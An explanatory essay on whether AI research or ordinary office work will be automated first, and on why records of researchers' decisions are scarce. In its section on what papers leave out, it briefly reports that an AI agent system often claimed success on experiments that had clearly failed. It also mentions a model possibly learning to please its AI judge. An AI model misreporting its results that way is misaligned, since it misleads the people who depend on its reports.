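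Models do better on some office work. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data, created APEX-Agents, a set of multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that the best model by September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 75.5%. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4% on a separate test of business automation.

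Employers set a higher standard. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on their own organisation's work. The test covered six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that an employee would have to meet. At any score below 100%, a person still has to find and fix the mistakes.

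The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch's charts and asked for a new one in the same style. Its chart crammed in too much information, while a human designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one. The model was given the relevant records and still missed what they had in common, so more records of the same kind might not have helped. The researchers had already dropped an easier task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and Epoch now partly automates it. Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that the newer models didn't meet the employee standard either.

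In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) help explain why a model can pass most of a banking test and still fall short as an employee. They reviewed the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and GDPval (OpenAI's test of professional tasks), and concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. A freelance brief, for example, comes with its files attached, whereas the bookkeeper had to work out that something was missing and whom to call about it.

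The ranking of models depends on the kind of task. Fable 5.2 scores nearly twice as high as Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, but Mowshowitz notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Opus 5.5 is still ahead on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval. A single figure for how much ordinary work AI can do would therefore be misleading.

### Work with hands

General-purpose language models can control robots with some success, which suggests that missing records of physical skill are not a hard limit. RoboDojo tests how well AI can control a simulated two-armed robot from camera images. Hinchcliffe reports that Fable 5.2 succeeded 64.9% of the time, compared with 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 also beat most AI systems built specifically for robots. According to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes, it improved even on robot tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for, and it used real robots to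 solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap.

Skill learned elsewhere can evidently make up for some missing demonstrations, but it's hard to say how many. RoboDojo supplies camera images, so it doesn't test the sense of touch a plumber uses to know when to stop turning, and a bottle cap is much easier to turn than a corroded valve in a cramped cupboard.

### Software went first

Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a change to a program is good enough to merge into a real open-source project. It scored 69.9% on another software test, FrontierSWE v2, as Franzen reports. These percentages can't be compared directly with the 41.3% for freelance projects, because each score depends on how hard the test is.

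Actual use of AI gives a better comparison. Daniel Paleka judged in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that coding agents were the only competent agents that year. At the end of 2025 the best agent could do six of the 240 freelance projects. *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research* (Linford, 2026) reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's coding agents were putting in 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and that the company had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new model had helped the company's engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

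The wider economy had changed much less. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy, and seven showed no evidence of it as of May. That was before most of the rise on the Remote Labor Index, and employers take time to reorganise, so the next few readings will be more informative. Freelance work shows some signs of change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, found in November that demand was shifting as AI use grew and that projects involving AI had larger budgets.

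Kosoy expected AI to automate a wide range of ordinary work before research. So far, AI has taken over much of the programming in AI research but has not yet taken over bookkeeping. Automation of freelance design and office work has lagged by about a year but is catching up fast. This doesn't fit the order Kosoy predicted well, but it doesn't refute Kosoy's conclusion, which was about AI that can replace a competent researcher. Programming is only part of that job, and AI's ability to choose experiments needs to be tested separately. AI may still become able to do most office jobs in full before it can do a researcher's job in full.

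### The case for ordinary jobs first

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett defend an order like Kosoy's on quite different grounds. Their argument is partly economic, about where AI would be most valuable, and partly technical, about what a researcher's job requires.

US output per unit of labour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Erdil and Barnett attribute about a fifth of this growth, or 0.4 percentage points, to research and development. Roughly half came from more and better equipment per worker, and much of the rest from things like better management and learning on the job. They estimate that a 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of a 1% increase in R&D. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on R&D labour. A company that wants to earn money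 from AI should therefore automate ordinary work, because that is where most of the spending already goes.

For the technical half, they went through 14 tasks that an official US survey lists for medical scientists. They judged that only six needed just abstract reasoning, which includes writing and coding, and only one of those six was among the five most important tasks. The other eight required things like handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They found a similar pattern across 12 research occupations, using GPT-4.5 to sort the tasks. They argue that an AI able to do all of this could already do most other jobs.

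Erdil and Barnett think research will be automated late because it draws on so many abilities, including coordinating with people and keeping a complex project on course. Their argument doesn't depend on a shortage of data, so they would expect even a company with perfect records of every researcher to automate many other jobs first.

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from medical scientists to AI researchers. AI researchers do nearly all their work on a computer and don't have to prepare tissue samples. Failed attempts also do little harm in AI research. An automated researcher can try a hundred ideas and keep the best one, but a bookkeeper can't pay 99 wrong invoices for every right one. AI research is also lightly regulated, and AI researchers' salaries are high enough to make replacing them worthwhile even if the AI is expensive to run.

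The economic half of the argument also has a gap. It concerns where AI will create the most value overall, but a company might still automate research first because better AI would help it automate everything else. Erdil and Barnett say that firms capture little of the value of their R&D, which weakens this incentive. But an AI company that finds a cheaper way to train models benefits immediately, at least until its rivals find it too.

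Erdil and Barnett answer that automating AI research alone wouldn't speed it up much, because researchers need experiments, and experiments need computing power. How much this matters depends on how well one can substitute for the other. A standard formula for the pace of research $Y$, given labour $L$ and computing power $C$, is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = 1 - \frac{1}{\sigma}$$

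with today's $L$ and $C$ both set to 1. The equal weights match Forethought's assumption. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily more labour makes up for too little computing power. Forethought's threefold speed-up from ten times the labour corresponds to $\sigma = 1$. Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. At that value, ten times the labour makes research 2.4 times as fast, a hundred times makes it 3.7 times as fast, and no amount of labour can make it more than about five times as fast. At $\sigma = 1$ there is no ceiling.

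So the two sides disagree enormously, but almost entirely about what would happen after the first tenfold increase in labour. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that nobody has a good estimate of $\sigma$ for AI research. Automating parts of research, such as programming, had never produced an explosion of progress, which they count as evidence for bottlenecks. But they wrote in the days of GPT-4.5, when coding agents did far less of the work than they do now, so that evidence is dated.

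### The case for AI research first

Paleka argues that every serious AI company is trying to automate AI research, because success there speeds up everything else. Other skills matter mainly for raising money. The industry is also small and can't pursue many priorities at once.

If so, slow progress can have different causes in different jobs. When AI is bad at some part of AI research, that is despite the best efforts of the people who know most about training it, whereas it may be bad at teaching because nobody has tried very hard to train it to teach. Paleka therefore expects the automation of AI research to advance fairly steadily, and other jobs to change later and more abruptly, once companies have finished with research and turn to them. For a year or two, public models might do much worse at tasks unrelated to AI research than they could with more training.

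Paleka also disputes that researchers' records are hard to get. AI companies employ the researchers, and many of their time-consuming tasks, such as running experiments and looking for odd results in data, are done by typing. The company can record the typing and train a model to imitate it. Paleka doesn't claim that this captures everything. In Paleka's view, nobody really knows how to train taste or the ability to invent ideas, and the likely approach is trial and error on the whole cycle from idea to result, which is slow because results come long after ideas.

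Performance on the Remote Labor Index rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months, which looks abrupt. But the rise came before anyone had finished automating AI research, so either companies have been working on automating research and ordinary jobs at the same time, or skills carry over between jobs more than Paleka expected. The robot results suggest that some of the rise came from skills carrying over.

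In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where very capable AI pays off well, including finance, law and chip design, rather than from the whole economy. Their test deliberately excludes government, real estate and insurance. If they are right, AI would affect a bank's analysts long before a council's clerks, even if both jobs were equally easy to record.

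### Missing data or lack of interest

Programmers leave good records, and AI companies wanted to automate programming more than bookkeeping. Either could explain why AI began automating programming first, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Paleka's short history of AI suggests that from about 2019 to 2023, what AI could do depended largely on what the web happened to contain. Companies trained on broad internet data, and models improved at many things that nobody had specifically aimed for. Since then, companies have gone back to choosing skills and finding or building the data for them. Kosoy was writing in 2020, when it made sense to treat the supply of data as given.

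Banking is a useful test because the two explanations lead to opposite predictions. Bankers leave few public records of how they build a financial model or check a deal, so if existing data determined the order in which jobs are automated, banking should lag. But banks pay well, and AI companies have hired bankers to demonstrate their work. A score of 75.5% on a test that includes investment banking suggests that paying experts for demonstrations can make up for a shortage of public records, at least on self-contained tasks.

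AI tests also cover jobs unevenly. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds tests for 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries. Developers usually need some way to measure a skill to improve it, so these counts roughly indicate where they are putting their effort. The counts also reflect which jobs are easy to test, since a nurse's shift, for example, can't be run inside a computer.

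A third explanation is that some work is easier to check, which may account for much of what the other two seem to explain. Software can test whether code works, so a company can train a coding model on millions of attempts without asking a human to check them. It can't train a model to design engagement rings this way as long as AI judges are still fooled by fakes. Neither a bigger budget nor more old ring designs would fully solve this.

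Kosoy's argument depends a lot on whether a shortage of data prevents automation or results from a lack of effort to automate the job. Most bookkeepers have never been recorded, probably because nobody has yet paid to do it, and that could change within months. AI companies have the most reason to collect records of researchers, who already work for them. If AI still can't do some part of research after several years of this attention, the obstacle is probably harder to remove than whatever is holding up bookkeeping.

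## Why records of researchers at work are scarce

Records of competent AI researchers at work are scarce, at least in public. Kosoy's fourth premise is that they are scarce because there are few such researchers, but this explains only part of the scarcity. Researchers also leave most of the process out of their papers and rely on some skills they have never put into words, so more researchers would produce more papers with the same gaps.

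### How few researchers there are

In August 2026, the data company Zeki found 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at 10 AI companies (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The count includes research scientists, machine-learning engineers and similar staff, but not managers, executives or interns. Zeki relied on public information, so the true number may be higher.

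A looser definition gives a much larger number. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts AI authors and inventors using data from Zeki, which identifies them by their research, datasets and models. The United States had 220,520 in 2025, and the 21 countries listed had about 523,000 in total. The worldwide total must be considerably higher, because the list omits China, which publishes more AI research than any other country. But many of these people apply AI to fields such as healthcare and have probably never tried to improve a leading model.

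Both groups are tiny compared with the general workforce. The International Labour Organization projects that 186 million people, or 4.9% of the labour force, will be unemployed in 2026 (Lennon, 2026, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*). That implies about 3.6 billion people in work. Roughly one worker in 7,000 is on the broad list of AI authors and inventors, and roughly one in 170,000 holds any of the 20,900 jobs.

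Even fewer people are worth imitating. Nolan writes that only a relatively small group has the experience to train and improve the leading models. Many of the 20,900 are also new to their jobs. Zeki estimates that headcount in these roles has grown by about 97% a year at OpenAI and 152% a year at Anthropic. At those rates, about half of OpenAI's researchers and engineers and 60% of Anthropic's would have joined within the past year, although some came with experience from rival labs.

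If each of the 20,900 wrote 2,000 words of code, messages and notes per working day, they would produce nearly 10 billion words in a 230-day working year. That is far less than the tens of trillions of tokens that leading models train on. But about a thousand examples can be enough for fine-tuning if the model already has most of the skill, so headcount alone is not much of a constraint for common research skills.

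The shortage matters more for skills that few people have ever used. For example, only a handful of teams have planned a training run on the scale of the latest models, so no amount of recording could produce a thousand independent examples of that decision. The 10 companies also compete, so none can train on the others' internal records. An equal split of the 20,900 people would give each company about 2,100.

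### What papers leave out

In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that scientific papers give a false picture of how scientists think. He objected to the order in which papers present events, and did not accuse scientists of misreporting their facts. A conventional biology paper presents the results as if the researcher had collected facts with no expectations and only afterwards wondered what they meant. Medawar argued that researchers actually start with a hypothesis, which determines which observations are relevant, which methods to discard and which experiments to run.

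Those choices are most of what people mean by research taste. Papers give a model the results of good taste but few examples of anyone using it. Researchers decide what to do next after each result, and their papers leave out most of those decisions. Medawar's complaint about the format applies less to machine-learning papers, which usually state their main idea on the first page, but they still describe the version that worked, in an order that makes it look planned.

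Medawar was concerned with what is missing from a published paper. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal drew attention to studies that never become papers at all. Journals prefer positive results, so researchers leave the rest in a file drawer. To see how much this could mislead a model, suppose that 20% of plausible ideas work, and that researchers publish 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Then

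$$P(\text{worked} \mid \text{published}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.82$$

Ideas in these papers succeed 82% of the time, but the true rate is 20%, so a model trained only on the papers would learn from a skewed sample. It would also have few examples of what a bad idea looks like before anyone tries it.

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, complain that AI's training data lacks records of how scientists work. They had built a system of six AI agents to write machine-learning papers with as little human help as possible. Three of its four projects failed, and the fourth led to a paper good enough for a conference of AI-written research. Trehan and Chopra point out that there are no records of how experts search the literature. A finished paper's reference list is a poor substitute because it contains only the papers the authors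 kept, and knowing which papers to ignore is arguably the more important skill.

They also quote the mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who found GPT-5 Pro overconfident in existing methods when they used it on open problems. Sawhney and Sellke weren't surprised, since mathematicians rarely write down why an obvious strategy fails. Models have become much better at mathematics since then, even though the literature still contains few failed attempts. So the lack of recorded failures can't be insurmountable, at least in a field where a computer can check the answer.

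The system's behaviour fits the complaint only loosely. It often reported success when an experiment had clearly failed. A model that had read mostly about successes might do this, but Trehan and Chopra attribute it to a different stage of training, in which people reward models for being agreeable. They used models from 2025, ran only four projects, and didn't test whether adding records of failure would have helped.

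### Skill that nobody has put into words

Even a researcher who wanted to write everything down could not. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell, and called the part they can't tell tacit knowledge. In one of his examples, a cyclist who starts to fall steers into the fall, along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of lean. Hardly any cyclist could state this rule, and learning it from a book would not keep a beginner upright.

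In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. None of them managed it from written descriptions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser, though such contact didn't guarantee success. The length of a certain wire mattered, for example, and some builders kept it short because they had copied a design in which it was short, without knowing that this was important.

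*The Agentification of Scientific Research* (Qi, 2026) describes the same problem from a working physicist's point of view. Papers usually leave out the failed attempts, intermediate decisions and practical tricks behind a result, so students have to learn these by working with someone who knows them. Qi's examples of what they learn this way include how to choose a promising direction and how to judge whether an unexpected result is an error or a discovery.

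Like the laser builders with their wire, AI researchers rely on knowledge that few would think to put in a paper. In one of Trehan and Chopra's projects, the system tested its hypothesis even though the baseline, the existing method it was supposed to improve on, was performing 95% below its published level. An experienced researcher would have stopped to look for a bug, because a comparison with a broken baseline is meaningless.

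Companies' hiring suggests that much of this knowledge still moves between companies when people change jobs. Zeki found that of the people who left research and engineering roles at Google DeepMind in the 12 months to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. It's hard to know how much of the knowledge they took with them was tacit, and some of it was probably easy to write down but secret.

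Tacit knowledge is a serious problem for a model that learns from explanations, but less so for one that learns from behaviour. A researcher might glance at the graph of a training run and stop the run because the curve looks wrong. The researcher may be unable to say what was wrong with it, but the graph and the decision to stop are both easy to store. With enough such pairs, a model could learn the judgement without anybody describing it, much as the laser builders copied a short wire. Qi is optimistic for a similar reason, and expects AI that works alongside scientists to encounter failed trials and workflow decisions that are absent from ordinary training data.

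A record of a researcher's work can capture a judgement only if the judgement leads to an action that leaves a trace. Medawar thought that hypotheses come from guesswork or inspiration, a process that belongs to psychology rather than logic. If so, even a complete record of a researcher's screen might show an idea appearing but not where it came from.

### Rebuilding research decisions from code

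In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of the missing process from public code. Many researchers keep their code in Git, a program that stores each saved change, called a commit, with its date and a short message. To build a dataset called ResearchTrails, Gong and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read each project's commits in order and pick out the research decisions.

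A single decision can take several commits. A researcher might rewrite one component of a model, update the training script and then plot the results, and GPT-5.6 Sol would group these three commits into one decision to study an alternative component. It had to quote the code behind every decision, and quotations that did not match the repository exactly were thrown out. It classified 57% of commits as irrelevant to the research.

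The papers came from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, between 2022 and 2025. Very few of them had a usable history.

| Stage | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| All papers indexed | 15,234 |
| Matching public code repository | 5,037 |
| Enough development before the paper appeared | 677 |
| At least five research decisions | 599 |

The final 599 projects are about 4% of the papers. To pass the third stage, a project needed at least five commits before the paper appeared, spread over at least 30 days, and at least two commit messages with words related to research. About 2,700 of the 5,037 repositories failed because they had too few commits. Their owners presumably worked elsewhere and uploaded a tidy version at the end. If so, many of the missing histories still exist on private computers, and the 4% reflects how much of the process researchers publish, which may be a small fraction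 of what they have.

The 599 projects contain 13,271 decisions, with a median of 15 per project. About half (51%) concern experiments, 39% concern the method itself, and 9% are ablations, which test how much each part or setting of a method matters. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 76.3% of the decisions as retained to the end of the project, 12.1% as superseded by a later choice and 11.5% as abandoned. The superseded and abandoned decisions add up to about 3,100 recorded changes of mind, from a starting set of more than 15,000 papers.

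The share of discarded ideas is almost certainly higher than those labels suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled a decision "retained" unless it saw evidence that the researchers had dropped it. An idea that somebody tried for an afternoon and deleted without saving would not appear at all.

One project in the dataset adjusts a trained network by changing the formula that its units apply to their inputs. Its history shows that the researchers introduced their first formula on 6 September 2024, replaced it four days later, and replaced it again in November. In between, they tried training on noisy data and gave up on it. Medawar found this kind of detail missing from papers. But the history doesn't include the researchers' reasons, and Gong and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol never to invent any. A model trained on such histories could learn that people often replace a first formula within days, but it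 would have to infer what was wrong with this one.

### Predicting what the researchers did next

To find out whether these histories teach anything that papers don't, Gong and colleagues gave a model the first few decisions in a project and asked it to predict the next one. An AI judge compared the prediction with what the researchers had really done, and gave it a score of

$$R = c + o, \qquad c, o \in \{0, 1, 2\}$$

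Here $c$ measures whether the prediction concerns the same part of the project, and $o$ whether it involves the same kind of action. The maximum score is 4. Suppose the researchers replaced their optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, with AdamW. Predicting that they would compare AdamW with the current optimizer before choosing scores 3, because the part is right and the action is close. Predicting that they would replace the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, scores 2, because the action is right but the part is wrong. Exact settings don't count, so a batch size of 128 matches one of 32.

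In a check of the judge, paraphrases of the true decision scored 4.00 on average, decisions written to be related but different scored 2.39, and unrelated ones scored 0.10.

The main experiment used 19 projects for training and 134 others for testing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made the predictions, with various kinds of help. "Skills" are pages of advice that a stronger model, Opus 5, wrote from the training projects. The scores below are averages over tests with one, two and three earlier decisions.

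| Help given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Two random example projects | 1.24 |
| All 19 example projects | 1.34 |
| The two most relevant example projects | 1.44 |
| Skills from the final papers | 1.33 |
| Skills from the decisions in scrambled order | 1.35 |
| Skills from the decisions in their true order | 1.62 |

Skills distilled from the decision histories beat those distilled from the final papers by 0.286. On average, advice from the papers was no better than no advice. It helped when the model had seen only one decision (1.50 against 1.26), but made predictions worse after that. Scrambling the order of the decisions removed almost all of the benefit, so the benefit came mainly from knowing which decisions tend to follow which. The results were similar with Opus 5 as the judge, with a gap of 0.26 between histories and papers.

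This is good evidence that process records contain something that papers lack, but the advice itself is rather mundane. If a project has data but no way of scoring results, the model should predict that the researchers will define one. When in doubt, it should predict a small extension of whatever they changed last. These rules would help anyone guess the next entry in a code history, but they would not necessarily help a student choose better experiments.

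Gong and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the first few decisions of 125 projects, which gave 375 examples. They began with ordinary imitation, which raised the score from 1.03 to 1.20. The score stopped improving after three passes through the data, even though the probability the model assigned to the researchers' real decisions kept rising.

They then used reinforcement learning. For each example, the model proposed eight possible next decisions, and the judge scored each of them. Training made proposal $k$ more or less likely according to how far its score was above or below the average of the eight:

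$$\hat{A}_k = R_k - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j$$

Reinforcement learning raised the score from 1.20 to 1.51. GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge in both training and testing, so the model might have just learned to produce what that judge scores highly. But the score also rose with Opus 5 as the judge, from 1.33 to 1.64, so this is unlikely to explain the whole gain. Reinforcement learning often replaces demonstrations, but here it depended on them, because the judge graded answers against the researchers' real decision.

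None of these scores can show that a model has become better at research. A model may get a low score for suggesting a better experiment than the researchers chose, and it gets full marks for repeating their mistake. The researchers later dropped nearly a quarter of the decisions in the dataset. Gong and colleagues measured similarity because, they acknowledge, nobody has settled how to evaluate an arbitrary research decision. They also describe two cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol first proposed a remedy for a problem, then, when given patterns from the dataset, proposed small tests to find the cause. That sounds like better taste, but two selected examples are weak evidence. A stronger test would be to carry out the model's suggestions and compare the results with the researchers' own.

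### Who has the records

AI researchers leave more digital traces than most scientists do. Their code, settings and results are all files on a computer, and the *AI Index Report* counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. A laser builder's adjustments are lost unless somebody films them, so ResearchTrails would be almost impossible to build for a field whose work happens at a laboratory bench.

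However, the companies with the strongest models publish little of this. In 2025, developers released 80 of 95 notable models without their training code, and made the code fully open source for only four. In 2020, the two groups were about the same size. Papers have also become harder to publish. Nolan cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo for some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. Public code is therefore a poor guide to how researchers at these companies work.

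AI companies can read their own repositories in full, including the early history that most NeurIPS authors never uploaded. Reconstructing their researchers' decisions from these repositories would also take little compute by their standards. GPT-5.6 Sol read about 1.2 billion tokens to produce ResearchTrails, while these companies train on trillions. So Kosoy's premise holds for a university or start-up that has to rely on public data, but it is much weaker for the companies most likely to automate AI research.

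Even a company's own files have gaps. A code history can show that a team dropped an experiment in March, but the reasons may have come up only in conversation. If a colleague talks someone out of a bad idea before any code exists, the files won't show it, although an experienced researcher's judgement may be most valuable at that stage. A company could ask its researchers to write such things down, but that would take up the time of people who are already in short supply.

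## Whether long projects need more data than short tasks

A company that filled these gaps would still have few records of complete projects. Suppose it recorded 1,000 researchers for 2,000 hours each, about a working year. The recordings would contain 2 million separate hours of work, but only 2,000 projects of 1,000 hours each. Collecting 2 million such projects would take the same people 1,000 years. Even the 20,900 researchers and engineers Zeki counted at 10 AI companies would need 48 years.

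This company has more than enough examples if a model can learn research an hour at a time, but its 2,000 projects may be too few if the model has to learn from whole projects. Kosoy's argument from coherence time gives a reason to count projects rather than hours.

### Averaging out the rest of the world

In a realizable setting, where one of the learner's hypotheses is true, it can learn by elimination. Imagine a programmer whose typing depended only on what was on the screen. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it after every observation, so hypotheses that predict badly lose out to the true one. If the true hypothesis starts with probability $w$, then

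$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{p^\star(x_t)}{p(x_t)} \le \log \frac{1}{w}$$

Here $p^\star(x_t)$ is the probability that the true hypothesis gave to the $t$-th observation, and $p(x_t)$ is the probability the learner gave it. The left side is the total loss in prediction from not knowing the truth from the start. If $w$ is one in a million, this loss is at most about 20 bits, the information in 20 coin tosses. That limit holds whether the recording lasts a day or a year, and however closely one hour resembles the next.

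Kosoy pointed out that real recordings also contain the effects of a world that none of the learner's hypotheses matches. The learner can still do about as well as its best hypothesis, but which hypothesis fits best may depend on the circumstances in which the recordings were made. If a manager was pressing for speed that month, the best fit may be the hypothesis that the programmer is careless by nature. To avoid this, the learner needs recordings from enough different circumstances for such influences to average out.

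How much recording that takes depends on the mixing time, which is how long a process takes to forget its present state. Rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely, but it says very little about the weather a month from now. A month of daily weather records therefore contains far fewer than 30 independent observations. The known convergence results for Bayesian learners in non-realizable settings, Kosoy wrote, all require ergodicity, meaning that one sufficiently long record shows everything in its proper proportions. A record of length $T$ from a process with mixing time $\tau$ contains roughly $T/\tau$ independent pieces, so the error in an average is about

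$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{\tau}{T}}$$

where $\sigma$ is how much the quantity varies. Kosoy takes the mixing time to be set by the length of an episode, such as a task or a project. Keeping the error constant then requires total recording time to grow in proportion to that length.

Two million recorded hours could cover 2 million one-hour tasks but only 2,000 projects of 1,000 hours each, so averages over the projects are about 32 times less precise. That is still enough projects to estimate the frequency of something that happens in half of them to within about one percentage point. But a model has to learn what people do in particular circumstances, and if only 50 of the projects involve a certain kind of setback, a similar estimate for those projects has an error of about seven points.

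The argument relies on proven guarantees, but learning may work in many cases they don't cover. It also assumes that every outside influence lasts for the whole project. A phone call may matter for an hour, while a cut in the computing budget matters until the end, so only the long-lasting influences are short of examples. A company can also record many of these. If the model can read the email that announced the budget cut, it no longer has to average out the cut's effects.

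### How errors build up

Long tasks might also need more data because mistakes lead to further mistakes. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an imitator's expected loss can grow with the square of a task's length. A model trained on an expert's records learns what to do in situations the expert faced. Once it makes a mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never faced, and do even worse. For example, recordings of good drivers rarely show a car halfway off the road.

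Suppose the model makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ at each step while it is still on the expert's path, and gets every step wrong after its first mistake. A first mistake at step $t$ of an $H$-step task spoils $H - t + 1$ steps, so

$$\text{expected wrong steps} \le \sum_{t=1}^{H} \epsilon\,(H - t + 1) = \epsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2} \le \epsilon H^2$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 steps, the bound $\epsilon H^2$ is 1,000, which allows every step to be wrong. A model that recovered immediately from each mistake would average one wrong step. The bound is loose here because the model has a 37% chance of finishing without a mistake. A model that never recovered would average 368 wrong steps, still far more than one.

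One remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, which lets the model do the task while an expert notes, at every step, what they would have done. According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, DAgger's loss grows with $\mu H$ rather than $H^2$, where $\mu$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. In AI research $\mu$ is often small, since a badly designed experiment usually wastes only some computing time. But DAgger needs experts to supervise the model's work, and the company is short of expert time.

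Foster, Block and Misra, who wrote that paper, also found conditions under which ordinary imitation avoids the problem. Their reasoning is easiest to follow for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Take a wrong hypothesis that departs from the expert at some point in a fraction $p$ of projects. A single departure is enough to rule it out, so it survives $n$ recorded projects with probability $(1-p)^n$. After enough projects, the only hypotheses left are those that hardly ever depart from the expert, and a model that never departs has no mistakes to compound. A longer project gives the model more opportunities to go wrong, but a longer recording also gives more opportunities to expose a bad hypothesis. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

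$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ is the average score of the expert or the imitator, $R$ is the highest possible score for a project, and $\Pi$ is again the set of models that training could produce. The length $H$ doesn't appear. It comes back in if every step earns its own point, because $R$ then equals $H$.

The table shows how the number of expert records needed for a given accuracy grows with length in their analysis.

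| Expert's behaviour | Rules the model learns | One score per project | A score for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same in the same situation | Shared by all steps | No growth | $H$ |
| Always the same in the same situation | Separate for each step | $H$ | $H^2$ |
| Varies | Shared by all steps | No growth | $H^2$ |

Foster, Block and Misra tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, *BeamRider*. They put the scores for every task length on the same scale and found that the gap between expert and imitator did not grow as the tasks got longer. In *BeamRider*, it shrank slightly. Results for generated text were similar but less clear.

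### Which of these conditions a research project meets

Language models exactly meet the condition that all steps share the same rules, because they use the same weights for every token. A single score per project is also a reasonable approximation, because a team that spends six months on a new training method mostly cares whether the method works in the end.

Two good researchers would run different experiments after the same result, and unrecorded influences make even a consistent researcher's choices look random in the records. With one score per project, the bound still doesn't depend on project length despite this variation, but learning is slower. Halving the error takes four times as many records instead of twice as many.

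Of the theory's conditions, research is least likely to meet realizability, which means that some model in the set matches the expert. Foster, Block and Misra mostly assume it. Rohatgi and colleagues found that without it, errors can grow with the length of the task. A model is unlikely to exactly match a researcher who learns for six months and reacts to things that the recording misses. So the newer theory doesn't refute Kosoy, but it shifts the disagreement to how closely a model has to approximate the expert.

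None of these formulas gives a usable number for a real model. A network with a billion 16-bit weights has so many possible settings that, with 2,000 projects, the bound on the loss is in the tens of millions, although the loss can't exceed 1. The formulas are more useful for showing how the quantities scale with each other. Even in the best case, $n$ counts whole projects, so recording time grows in proportion to their length. If a thousand examples are enough to bring out a skill that a model mostly has already, as some fine-tuning results suggest, then a thousand 1,000-hour projects would take a million hours to record, half of what the imaginary company has. On the optimistic reading of the theory, recording enough long projects is therefore expensive but feasible.

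### The argument about long-form data

In a 2025 LessWrong post, a critic of *AI 2027*, a scenario whose forecasters expected a superhuman coder by March 2027, made a more practical version of the argument. The critic argued that a model could not work reliably on projects lasting months without training on records of such projects. These records would need to show the workflow, meaning the whole sequence of inputs, attempts and feedback that led to each product, rather than only the final product. The critic thought almost no such records were public and estimated, partly from a simulation, that the shortage might delay a superhuman coder by years or even decades.

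Part of the case concerns memory. A coder on a six-month project has to take account of old code, error reports, results and feedback, which the author estimated at a million tokens or more. Language models use a mechanism called attention to weight earlier tokens, and the weights add to 1. With $N$ tokens the average weight is $1/N$, so the author concluded that longer inputs must spread attention more thinly.

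The average does fall, but a model needs a large weight on the few tokens that matter, and the average says little about those. If one token scores $g$ points above all the others, its weight is

$$\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g} + N - 1}$$

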